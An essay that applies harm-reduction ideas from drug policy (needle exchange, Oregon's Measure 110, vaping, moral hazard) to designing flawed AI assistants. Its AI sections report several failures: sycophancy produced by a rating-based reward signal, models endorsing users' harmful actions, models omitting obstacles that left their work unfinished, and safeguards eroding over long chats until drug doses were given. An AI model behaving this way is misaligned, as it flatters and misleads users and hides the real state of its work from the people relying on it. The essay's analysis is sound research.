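# Harm Reduction Instead of Prohibition in the Design of Imperfectly Aligned AI

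## Harm reduction, misaligned assistants and the four design tools

Harm reduction is a public-health approach that lowers the damage a risky activity does without making abstinence a condition of help. It developed in the 1980s in response to drug injection and HIV, and its advocates also apply it to alcohol, tobacco and medicines. The same reasoning may help in designing AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which sometimes flatter people, mislead them or encourage them to rely on the product too much. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. A company that knows of such faults can withdraw the product or make it refuse whole subjects. It can also try to make continued use less harmful while it works on the faults.

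### Needle exchange, abstinence and prohibition

Needle exchange is the standard example of harm reduction. People who inject drugs share syringes when sterile ones are hard to get, and blood left in a shared syringe can pass HIV and hepatitis to the next user. An exchange takes in used syringes and hands out sterile ones. Clients may go on injecting heroin and facing its other dangers, but a sterile syringe won't infect them with these viruses. Staff also gain regular contact with people whom clinics seldom see, and many programmes use that contact to offer blood tests, condoms and referral to treatment.

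Prohibition means preventing an activity altogether. A legislature bans it, a seller withdraws the product, or a developer has an AI assistant refuse. A common worry about prohibition is displacement, in which a blocked or limited activity moves to another product, person or place. For example, Des Jarlais (2017) recounts in *Harm reduction in the USA* that Amsterdam's needle exchange began after a large central pharmacy stopped selling needles and syringes to drug users, who still needed them.

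Harm reduction does not oppose abstinence, though its supporters have disagreed about where abstinence belongs. In March 1988 the British minister Tony Newton told the House of Commons that services should encourage people to use drugs more safely "as an intermediate goal in getting them to stop drug misuse altogether" (Hansard, 1988). The International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2010) placed abstinence at the far end of a hierarchy of goals, as desirable but hard to reach, and keeping people alive as the most urgent goal. Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction?*, published by the same organisation under its new name, instead treats abstinence as an individual choice that services should not impose. All three views support helping people who have not quit.

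*Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic* traces harm reduction to 1926, when Sir Humphrey Rolleston, president of Britain's Royal College of Physicians, proposed treating opium addiction with morphine or heroin. Still, in *Are we anywhere near there yet?*, Drucker and Crofts (2017) regard AIDS as the main reason that harm reduction emerged when it did. *30 Years on Selected Issues in the Prevention of HIV* reports that once an HIV test became available in the mid-1980s, researchers found the virus in more than half of drug injectors in New York and Edinburgh and a third of those in Amsterdam. Amsterdam had opened a small needle exchange in 1984 to combat hepatitis B, under pressure from a drug users' association called the Junkies' Union, and it quickly expanded the scheme. Liverpool's exchange opened in October 1986 in a modified toilet, according to Exchange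 Supplies' *The history of needle sharing*. British ministers were cautious, and Newton told Parliament that early findings from 15 pilot schemes did not yet justify recommending more of them. In the United States, opponents added a clause to a 1988 funding bill that barred federal money for exchanges until the health secretary found them "safe and effective". At the time, the federal government was refusing to fund the research that could have settled the question. Later studies, initially funded by private foundations, linked the exchanges to lower HIV transmission.

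### Misalignment in a deployed assistant

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system does and what its users or developers want or would endorse. In consumer assistants it often takes mundane forms. An assistant may be sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, or it may encourage dependence, so that people return to it more than is good for them. Dependence is most concerning with companion chatbots, which are designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, but the concern extends to general assistants. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI admitted that its GPT-4o model had, in rare instances, missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

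Assistants can also be falsely confident, presenting a shaky answer as firmly as a sound one or reporting a job as finished when part of it failed. Safeguards can weaken over long chats. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, used ChatGPT for eighteen months, during which its answers to his drug questions shifted from refusals to specific doses. He died in May 2025 with kratom, Xanax and alcohol in his system, and his parents sued OpenAI a year later.

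The best-documented case of sycophancy is an OpenAI update that lasted less than a week. On 24 April 2025 the company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

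The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings could favor agreeable answers because users sometimes prefer them.

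The checks before launch missed the model's sycophancy because none of them measured it. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' feedback. Those users had presumably reported their preferences accurately, and OpenAI mistakenly treated liking an answer as evidence that the answer did them good.

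*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) first compares how often AI models and people endorse a user's actions. The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They counted how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, as a share of all replies that took a side. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where posters describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. In 2,000 cases where readers had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included deceit and forged signatures.

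Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either supported or disagreed with them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

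| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right", sycophantic versus non-sycophantic | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic setting, but still clear. Neither changing the tone nor labelling the author as an AI significantly changed it. Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in both the first experiment and the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

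The experiments compared an approving assistant with a disapproving one. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the measured difference may therefore come from the disapproving assistant making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. The "dependence" in the title refers to participants' stated intention to return after a single session, and nobody tracked whether they did. Neither limitation affects the finding that people preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends, and that finding matches what happened at OpenAI.

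Much newer models still show other kinds of measured failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the models it released in November 2026, has a section on "Blocker Deception". The company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new models did worse in this area than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who isn't told about an obstacle may not realize that the work is incomplete. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), complaining that Astra often misjudges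 what the user wanted and "seems pretty misaligned to me", though this is one heavy user's impression rather than a measurement.

### The four design tools

A designer who accepts that an assistant will have faults for some time needs a way to count what those faults cost. Total harm is the product of three quantities:

total harm = number of users × times each person uses the product × harm per use

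Sycophancy can make a conversation more harmful and also make people more inclined to have another.

Friction is a delay, question or extra step that a designer adds to interrupt automatic use. Examples include the prompt about a forgotten attachment that an email program shows before sending a message, and the break reminders that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in August 2025.

A default limit is a cap that applies unless the user changes it. For example, a bank limits daily cash machine withdrawals, but a customer who needs more can ask the bank to raise the limit. Most people leave such settings alone, so the starting figure matters a good deal.

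Usage feedback shows people their own pattern of use, like a phone's weekly report of the hours spent in each app. It doesn't restrict use, and it works only if the person reads it and is bothered by what it shows.

An exit option makes it easy to end a conversation, reach a person or leave a product. A familiar example is the telephone menu that lets a caller press zero to speak to a person. An assistant might offer a counsellor's number, or accept a user's goodbye without trying to prolong the conversation.

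These tools mainly affect how often and how long people use an assistant, although a well-placed question can also stop someone from taking a single dangerous step. None of them changes what the model writes, so taking a break does not make its answers less sycophantic.

People may also respond to protection by taking more risk. In risk compensation, people behave less carefully because an activity has become or seems safer, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car in front more closely. In moral hazard, people take more risk because someone or something else bears or softens the consequences, as when the owner of an insured bicycle stops locking it. If a safety feature halves the harm per use but use more than doubles, total harm goes up.

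### Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it breaks

The comparison with drug use holds best for demand, because many people will ask a machine for personal advice whatever anyone recommends. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a human for "serious conversations". The comparison also holds for preference, since drug users generally like what the drug does and users of a sycophantic assistant like the approval. Customer choice alone is therefore unlikely to remove the hazard in either case.

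The method of harm reduction also applies to AI assistants. The International Harm Reduction Association tells practitioners to ask which specific risks a drug brings, what causes them and what would reduce them. For HIV, the cause was used syringes, which an exchange could replace without requiring people to stop injecting. In a chat about a family quarrel, the harm comes from the assistant's unearned approval, not the request for advice, so a designer can reduce the approval without blocking the subject.

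The comparison with drugs fails mainly because an AI company controls its product. A needle exchange cannot change what heroin does to the body or what dealers mix into it, but an AI company can change the assistant itself. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days. That October it changed ChatGPT's default model again after working with more than 170 mental-health experts, and in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) it reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its own standard for people in distress. Harm reduction for drugs starts from people who are "unable or unwilling to stop", which may describe a user but does not excuse a manufacturer. A company that knows its assistant is sycophantic can soften the problem with break reminders, but they do not excuse leaving a fault it could repair. Developers also face a moral hazard, since a visible safety feature may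 reduce the pressure on them to do the harder work of repairing the assistant.

Repairs that cut bad responses by 65 to 80% still leave 20 to 35% of them, and the GPT-6.2 results show that a new model can do worse than its predecessor on a particular fault. The four tools are a reasonable way to limit the harm from faults that remain after a repair or have not yet been repaired.

Drugs are also a more visible hazard than sycophantic AI. People who inject heroin know they are doing it and can act on advice about how to do it more safely. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, often called the sycophantic assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much. A warning label, one of the cheapest measures in public health, therefore looks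 weak against sycophancy.

Finally, some of the harm falls on people who never chose to use the assistant. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other party in a dispute, 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Drug use also harms others, and Newton's 1988 statement in Hansard named the sexual partners of drug users and the babies of infected mothers. But a sterile syringe protects both the user and the partner. With sycophancy, the interests of the user and the other person can conflict, because the user leaves satisfied while the other person gets no apology. Break reminders and usage reports reach only the user, and thumbs-up ratings don't account for the other person.

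## What harm reduction has achieved in public health, and where the evidence is disputed

The best evidence for harm reduction is for needle exchange and opioid agonist treatment, two services for people who inject drugs. In opioid agonist treatment, a clinic prescribes methadone or buprenorphine to replace illicit opioids. Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos (2024) gathered 33 systematic reviews published between 1998 and 2021 in *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, the broadest survey of the research. They concluded that needle exchange probably lowers the risk of HIV and hepatitis C infection by 10 to 40%, and opioid agonist treatment by 50 to 60%. They found the evidence inconclusive for supervised injection sites and for take-home naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. They rated 17 of the 33 reviews as low or critically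 low in quality, and only six as high.

### Needle exchange and opioid agonist treatment

Researchers usually report these effects as a relative risk, which is the risk of infection among people who use a service divided by the risk among people who don't. A relative risk of 0.60 means users of the service had a 40% lower risk, and a figure above 1 means they had a higher risk. The table gives the main pooled results that Tonin and colleagues collected. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

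| Infection and evidence | Needle exchange | Opioid agonist treatment | Services combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, two reviews of 12 studies each | 0.66 (0.43–1.01) | 0.60 (0.42–0.85) | – |
| Hepatitis C, review of 26 studies | 1.62 (1.04–2.52) | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) | 0.25 (0.07–0.83) |
| Hepatitis C, review of 28 studies | 0.79 (0.39–1.61) | 0.50 (0.40–0.63) | 0.26 |
| Hepatitis C, individual records from 6 studies (odds ratios) | 0.48 (0.25–0.93) | 0.41 (0.21–0.82) | – |

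Estimates of the effect of opioid agonist treatment agree fairly well, but those for needle exchange do not. When reviewers include only the better studies, the estimated reduction in HIV infection is larger, with a ratio of 0.42, or 58% less infection among people who use exchanges. For hepatitis C, the estimates range from 62% more infection among people who use exchanges to about half as much. Sterile syringes are very unlikely to transmit hepatitis C, so the highest estimate probably arises because people already at greater risk are more likely to use exchanges.

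This is confounding, which occurs when the people who use a service differ from those who don't in some way that also affects the result. People who inject several times a day have the most reason to visit an exchange and the most chances to catch a virus, so a plain comparison can make a useful exchange look harmful. Opioid agonist treatment may instead look more effective than it is, because someone who accepts daily methadone may already have decided to cut down. Researchers try to correct for such differences statistically, but they can do so only for those they have measured. The lowest figure for needle exchange in the table, 0.48, comes from an analysis that made this correction for 2,986 people and looked at exchanges with high coverage, which give clients most or all of the syringes they need.

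Randomised trials of needle exchange would avoid selection bias, because chance would decide who got the service, but they are rare. Researchers would have to withhold syringes from people they expect to catch HIV without them, and participants could pass sterile syringes between groups. Much of the evidence therefore comes from observational studies, many of which rely on people's own reports of how often they share needles.

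Counselling and education are easier to randomise than syringe provision, but the results are weaker. One review of 37 trials with 10,190 participants found that behavioural programmes slightly reduced drug injecting but had no clear effect on needle sharing. Another, of 43 trials in low-income countries, found no effect on unsafe injecting. A third, of 24 trials, did find less sharing, and Tonin and colleagues judged the evidence moderately favorable overall. Bias in the observational studies may explain some of the difference in results between advice and syringes. But people who already know that sharing is dangerous may also benefit more from clean syringes than from further warnings.

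The largest reductions, around 75% for hepatitis C, appear where people get both syringes and opioid agonist treatment, though Tonin and colleagues suspect that the treatment accounts for most of the effect. Few people get either in the recommended amount. The World Health Organization's targets are 300 syringes a year for each person who injects and opioid agonist treatment for 40 in every 100. A multinational study put the actual figures at 33 syringes and 16 people. About two thirds of people who inject do so at least daily, so for them 33 syringes would last about a month.

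Prisons come close to complete prohibition, so studying them can show how it affects people who keep using drugs. In *Drug use among people in prison*, Favril, Strang and Fazel (2025) report that in recent surveys in wealthy countries, 50 to 60% of people who used drugs before prison stopped once inside. Across 22 countries, however, about a third of prisoners used drugs during their sentence. Those who kept injecting shared needles more often than they had outside, probably because sterile equipment was scarce. Drug testing may also push some prisoners from cannabis to opioids, which leave the body sooner. Prison thus reduces how many people use drugs and how much they use, but makes some of the remaining use more harmful. Opioid agonist treatment reduces illicit opioid use in prison too, although one review found no significant effect on HIV or hepatitis C infection there. Favril and colleagues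 call for more research on needle programmes in prisons.

### Supervised consumption and take-home naloxone

At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs they bought elsewhere while staff watch for overdoses. Insite, which opened in Vancouver in 2003, was the first officially approved site in North America. Tonin and colleagues found two reviews of such sites. In one, six of eight studies reported fewer overdoses or overdose deaths. In the other, four of five studies reported the same, six of seven reported that more people entered drug treatment, and five of seven found no change in crime and public nuisance.

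Those counts don't show how large the effects were, though they look encouraging. The studies measured different outcomes against different comparisons, so neither review could combine them into a single estimate. *Safe Supply at Insite, North America's First Supervised Consumption Site* (Fairbairn, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that such sites prevent fatal overdoses as high-quality. That is a stronger claim than Tonin and colleagues' material supports, and some of the paper's authors work for the regional health authority. Trained staff can plausibly save someone who stops breathing in front of them, but a site's effect on deaths across a city also depends on how much of the city's drug use takes place there.

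The evidence for take-home naloxone has a similar gap. In one review, 2,249 of 2,336 recorded uses (96%) ended with a reversed overdose. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those people would have survived anyway, or whether having naloxone at hand led anyone to take more risk. A second review estimated that people use about 9% of kits within three months of receiving them.

### E-cigarettes: smokers who quit and teenagers who start

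The trial evidence is much better for nicotine. Smokers who want to quit will often accept random assignment, and researchers can give the comparison group patches or gum instead of nothing. The August 2026 edition of Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, a continually updated review, covers 80 studies and 29,861 adult smokers. Of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to quit, 8 to 10 might stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 who use patches, gum or other nicotine replacement, 6 who use e-cigarettes without nicotine, and 5 who have counselling alone or no support.

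The reviewers have high confidence in the advantage over nicotine replacement, which rests on 11 studies and 4,114 people. They are less sure of the advantage over counselling or no support, because participants in those studies knew which treatment they were getting. Even at the best figure, 90 of 100 smokers do not quit this way. The product still helps because it gives smokers nicotine without the tobacco smoke that causes most of the disease. Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, the review's senior author, said in Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods* that regulated e-cigarettes are "substantially less harmful than smoking". The trials showed no sign of serious short-term harm, but they were too short to establish the long-term risks and did not test illicit products.

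All of this concerns adults who already smoke, but the dispute is about how vaping affects young people who don't. Vaping might lead them on to cigarettes, which researchers call the gateway hypothesis. It might instead replace cigarettes they would otherwise have smoked. Or the same teenagers may be drawn to both, with neither habit causing the other.

In *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people*, Begh, Conde and colleagues (2025) reviewed 126 studies of e-cigarettes and youth smoking and found that results differed by type of study. Studies that followed individuals consistently found that young people who vaped were more likely to start smoking later. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Vaping triples the risk of cigarette smoking in young people*, a later review of 56 reviews found that they had about three times the risk. The studies of whole populations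 that Begh and colleagues reviewed mostly pointed the other way. Of 21 that examined the availability of e-cigarettes, 15 linked easier access to less youth smoking, or restrictions to more, and 12 of those results were statistically significant. Four found the opposite and two found no association. In one American study, each extra dollar of tax on e-cigarettes was associated with a 3.7 percentage point increase in recent smoking among people aged 18 to 25.

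Begh and colleagues rated the certainty of both bodies of evidence as very low, and judged none of the studies they assessed to be at low risk of bias. Hartmann-Boyce, who also worked on this review, argues in an article from UMass Amherst that if vaping were causing American children to take up smoking on a wide scale, national smoking rates would show it. This argument works better against a large gateway effect, because a long decline in smoking could hide a small one. Australian researchers writing in InSight+ (2025) reported such a pattern. They found that youth smoking kept falling as vaping rose, but more slowly, even after they adjusted for the price of cigarettes.

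The latest American figures on youth vaping don't settle the dispute, but they limit how large the harm can be. According to the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*, 5.2% of middle and high school students vaped in 2025 and 1.4% smoked cigarettes, and use of e-cigarettes and use of smoked tobacco had both fallen since 2022. At least 3.8% of students therefore vaped without currently smoking cigarettes. Some of them would have smoked without e-cigarettes. The rest are new nicotine users, and any harm they suffer must be weighed against the benefit to adults who quit smoking.

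### Oregon's Measure 110

The best-known reversal of a policy linked to harm reduction was in Oregon. Voters approved Measure 110 in November 2020 by 58% to 42%. From February 2021, possession of a small amount of any drug brought a $100 fine instead of a criminal charge, and people could avoid the fine by calling a hotline. The measure also redirected more than $100 million a year in cannabis tax to treatment and other services. Overdose deaths more than doubled between 2020 and late 2023. In 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again, starting in September.

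Fentanyl makes the rise in deaths hard to interpret. This very potent synthetic opioid spread through the American drug supply from east to west over several years. In *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) identified the half-year in which each state saw the largest jump in fentanyl's share of the drugs police sent to laboratories. In Oregon, it was the first half of 2021, when Measure 110 also took effect.

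They then used trends in other states to estimate how many people would have died in Oregon without the measure. Without adjusting for fentanyl, actual deaths exceeded this estimate by 1.83 per 100,000 people in each half-year, or roughly 310 deaths over 2021 and 2022. After the adjustment, they were 0.51 per 100,000 below it. The confidence interval ran from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect. In neighbouring Washington, deaths rose faster after the state supreme court struck down the drug possession law in February 2021 and legislators restored criminal penalties that July.

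Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, reached the opposite conclusion with an additional year of data. They compared each state with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier overdose deaths had followed a similar path. They estimate that between 2021 and 2023, Oregon had about 1,186 more overdose deaths, and Washington about 1,895 more, than they would have had without decriminalization.

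The disagreement is largely about how to measure fentanyl. Zoorob and colleagues used fentanyl's share of all laboratory reports, but Hall and colleagues object that decriminalisation itself could change that share. Suppose police send in 100 samples and 20 contain fentanyl. If officers then stop making arrests for possession and send in only 60 samples, of which 20 contain fentanyl, the share rises from 20% to 33% even though there is no more fentanyl on the street. Adjusting for the share would then attribute to fentanyl deaths that the policy may have caused. Hall and colleagues still found an increase in deaths when they used other measures of fentanyl.

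Their most persuasive check applied the same method to Oregon's other neighbours. City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, an opinion piece by an opponent of decriminalisation, reports no comparable excess in California, Nevada or Idaho. Fentanyl surged in those states at about the same time, but they did not decriminalise. However, three states are a small comparison group, and a fentanyl wave can be larger in one state than in another. The Washington estimate is also hard to explain by decriminalisation alone, because possession was a crime again there for most of the period. Lighter enforcement may matter more than whether possession is formally a crime. Another 2026 study, described in the American Council on Science and Health's *On Oregon's "Failed Experiment"*, examined when overdose trends shifted in Oregon and its neighbours, and concluded that decriminalisation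 was not the main cause.

The effect of decriminalisation on deaths is unresolved, but no study has clearly shown that it reduced them. This is a poor result, because its supporters hoped it would save lives.

Oregon's shortage of treatment services is a separate explanation for the disappointing results, and the evidence for it is firmer. When Measure 110 passed, Oregon ranked 50th in the country for access to drug treatment, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Too Early to Tell* (2023), and a university study found that services fell 49% short of demand. Most of the new money did not reach providers until after August 2022, eighteen months after the penalties ended. Studies of deaths in 2021 and 2022 therefore mainly test the effect of removing penalties with little of the promised care in place.

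State auditors wrote in the Oregon Secretary of State's *Measure 110 Lacks Stability, Coordination, and Clear Results* (2025) that Oregon decriminalised dangerous drugs "without any treatment system in place". Few people with citations called the hotline, which cost about $7,000 for each relevant call under its first contractor. By 2025 the state had awarded about $800 million in grants, but the auditors could not determine whether the spending had reduced overdoses because the Oregon Health Authority had not collected the necessary data.

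Recriminalisation has not yet solved the treatment problem either. People caught with drugs can now enter "deflection", a programme of treatment and support in place of prosecution, if their county offers it. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that in roughly the first year, 1,727 people qualified and 1,308 entered, but about 48% did not complete the programme. Overdoses began falling in 2024, in line with the national trend, so the fall should not be credited to the new law. Blaming Measure 110 for the whole of the earlier rise was a similar mistake.

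### British Columbia's decriminalisation and safer supply

British Columbia tried a similar policy as a three-year pilot. From 31 January 2023, an exemption let adults there possess small amounts of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine and MDMA without criminal penalties. About fifteen months later, in May 2024, the Canadian government limited the exemption to private homes, shelters, some clinics and sites such as supervised consumption rooms, according to a timeline in Lethbridge News Now. The exemption expired on 31 January 2026, and the BC Centre for Disease Control's *Decriminalization in B.C.* confirms that the province did not renew it.

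Health Minister Josie Osborne pointed to public drug use and street disorder, as Lazenby (2026) reported in *Decriminalization won't be renewed*. Critics also blamed the pilot for failing to control the overdose crisis, according to CFJC Today's *B.C. to end drug decriminalization project, after 'challenging' three-year-experiment* (2026). JURIST's *British Columbia's failed drug decriminalization pilot program leaves toxic crisis unresolved* argues that the pilot had neither enough time nor meaningful implementation. Disorder is a reason to restrict where people may use drugs, which the province had already done in 2024. The complaint about overdoses is hard to assess, as it was in Oregon, because a poisonous and changing drug supply can raise deaths under any possession law.

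Under safer supply, doctors prescribe pharmaceutical opioids of known strength so that patients need fewer street drugs, which is close to what Rolleston proposed in 1926. Unlike decriminalisation, this removes the danger of not knowing how much fentanyl is in a dose. The main worry is diversion, in which patients sell or give away what they receive.

Insite began prescribing powdered fentanyl in April 2022. Patients take it on the premises, return the capsules and stay for observation, which limits diversion. Fairbairn and colleagues describe a homeless man in his fifties who was injecting up to 500 mg of street opioids a day. After a year in the programme he used about 50 mg roughly twice a week. During that year he overdosed on street drugs four times, all at Insite, where staff revived him. The case shows how the service is meant to work, but one patient is not enough to establish that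 it is effective. Only 33 people had joined Insite's safer-supply programme, 14 of them on powdered fentanyl. Fairbairn and colleagues cite studies from several parts of Canada that suggest prescribed supply lowers overdose deaths among people at the highest risk. Several provinces have nonetheless been closing safer-supply programmes and consumption sites.

### Normalisation, disorder and money

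Critics make three complaints about harm reduction. The broadest is normalisation, the claim that when a government hands out syringes or approves vapes, the habit seems acceptable and more people take it up. The evidence on needle exchange is reassuring but incomplete. One review collected by Tonin and colleagues linked attendance at exchanges to slightly less drug injecting, and another found no evidence of an effect on injecting behaviour in most of its studies. But these studies followed people who already injected, so they don't show whether exchanges lead other people to start.

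E-cigarettes are a better test of the complaint, which has some force in their case. Millions of people who would never pick up a syringe might try a flavored vape, and companies earn money when they do. One reply is to keep the product available to smokers and make it harder for others to get. The FDA recently authorized four flavored e-cigarettes that work only after the user passes an age check and pairs the device with a smartphone, and that repeatedly use biometrics to check that the user is at least 21. AI assistants resemble vapes more than syringes in that their makers profit from new users. A safety feature that also serves as advertising could therefore expose more people to the assistants' remaining faults.

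Complaints about local disorder ended British Columbia's pilot. They also weighed heavily in Oregon, where City Journal's writer describes an open-air drug market across much of downtown Portland in 2023. Supporters rightly answer that supervised consumption sites, which bring drug use indoors, have mostly not increased crime or nuisance, but this does not address decriminalisation. In Oregon, the Secretary of State's auditors found that police had few tools for dealing with people who possessed drugs and that there were fewer interventions with people using them in public. Many police forces stopped issuing citations. Public drug use harms neighbours who have to walk past it, even if decriminalisation has no effect on deaths.

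The third complaint is that harm reduction diverts money from treatment. Opioid agonist treatment is itself a treatment, so the complaint does not apply to the service with the strongest results. Measure 110 also moved cannabis tax revenue from schools, state agencies and local government to addiction services. The critics do have a point about how Oregon spent some of it. The auditors calculated that the money for the little-used hotline could have paid for six months of residential treatment in custody for more than 600 adults.

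### What the successful programmes have in common

Needle exchange, opioid agonist treatment and e-cigarettes each target a specific cause of harm. People who inject drugs can catch HIV from blood in a used syringe, so needle exchanges supply sterile ones. Opioid withdrawal drives people to inject several times a day, so agonist treatment provides a long-acting medicine. Smokers fall ill mainly from burning tobacco, so e-cigarettes supply nicotine without smoke.

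Decriminalisation removes the threat of arrest, which can wreck a person's life, but it doesn't directly prevent overdoses. Fentanyl kills because a dose is stronger than the user expects, and a lighter penalty doesn't change the dose. The policy could reduce overdoses only by encouraging people to seek help, and in Oregon much of that help was missing. A break reminder in a sycophantic AI assistant has a similar weakness, since a person can act on one flattering answer before the reminder appears.

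Successful programmes are also easy to use. In one review, people who got syringes through pharmacies had about half the odds of sharing them. Smokers can buy a vape where they buy cigarettes. In Oregon, by contrast, people could call a hotline to avoid a fine that many police forces had stopped issuing, but hardly anyone called.

The last shared feature is a link to care. A needle exchange can refer clients to opioid agonist treatment, and people who get both have the largest reductions in hepatitis C. The link is weaker with e-cigarettes, though Cochrane's reviewers advise smokers to ask a stop-smoking service or a clinician which method suits them. The link helps only if care is available, and Oregon ended its penalties eighteen months before most of the money for care arrived.

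These features make success more likely but don't guarantee it. Supervised consumption sites have all four: staff are present when an overdose happens, they have the means to reverse it, people can walk in, and the site can refer them to treatment. The evidence that such sites reduce deaths is still inconclusive after more than twenty years of Insite.

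## Moral hazard: whether safer use leads to more harm overall

Making an activity safer can increase the total harm it does if people respond by doing it much more, or much less carefully. Economists have raised this objection, usually called moral hazard, against naloxone and needle exchange. The change in behaviour may offset only part of the safety gain, so that a measure saves fewer lives than its designers expected, or it may outweigh the gain, so that the measure increases deaths. Only an overall increase in deaths is a reason to abandon the measure, and whether that happens depends on how much behaviour changes.

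### How much extra use cancels a safety gain

The drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter calculate total harm by multiplying the number of users, use per user and harm per use. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco policy, cites their 2001 version of this formula. An earlier version, quoted in Marlatt's *Harm Reduction Come As You Are*, multiplied total use by average harm per unit. MacCoun (1996), in *Psychology of Harm Reduction*, had already treated harm per use and total harm as separate policy targets. Total harm can rise while harm per use falls because, as the National Academies chapter explains, a less dangerous habit may attract new people, give current users less reason to quit, draw former users back or encourage heavier use.

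Suppose a safety measure cuts harm per use by a fraction *r*, and total use then grows by a fraction *g*. Total use here means the number of users times use per user. The new total is:

new harm = old harm × (1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*)

Harm rises only if (1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*) is greater than 1. Dividing both sides by (1 − *r*) and subtracting 1 gives the break-even point:

*g* > *r* / (1 − *r*)

| Cut in harm per use | Growth in use that cancels it |
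|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

If a hypothetical assistant has 1 million users who each spend 10 hours a month on it, and 2 harmful episodes occur per 100,000 hours, the total is 200 episodes a month. A version that is 30% safer per hour would cause 140 with the same amount of use. If use grew by 20%, it would cause 168, still an improvement, but if use grew by 50%, it would cause 210. Modest increases can also combine to pass the break-even point. With 20% more users, each spending 20% more time, total use would grow by 44% and the assistant would cause about 202 episodes.

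Increased use is therefore more likely to cancel a small safety gain than a large one. Use would have to grow tenfold to cancel a 90% reduction in harm per use, but a feature that reduces harm per use by 5% increases total harm if it also raises use by 6%.

The calculation works only if *r* is the reduction that remains after people have adjusted their behaviour. If developers measure a 30% reduction in testing but careless use shrinks it to 10% in practice, the break-even growth falls from 43% to 11%.

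Some extra use may also replace something worse. Cawley and Dragone (2023), in *Harm Reduction*, model what happens when a less harmful substitute for an addictive product appears, as e-cigarettes did for smokers. In their model, past use builds up an addiction that makes further use more attractive and adds to the health damage. Whether the substitute improves health depends on how enjoyable and addictive it is and how readily people swap it for the original. The model can produce either the switching that supporters of e-cigarettes hope for or the new users and gateway effect that critics fear. Counting only the new product would miss both the harm it prevents elsewhere and any harm it leads to.

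### Seat belts, air bags and HIV treatment

Road safety is the oldest test of the objection. According to the National Academies, a substantial literature shows that drivers in safer cars do speed more, but that the overall toll of death and injury still falls. This refuted the economist Sam Peltzman, who reported in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and that this more than offset the improvement. One 1993 study estimated that air bags cut road deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%. It also found that deaths fell among occupants but rose among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car, as Peltzman had found too, so the riskier driving harmed people whom the safety features didn't protect.

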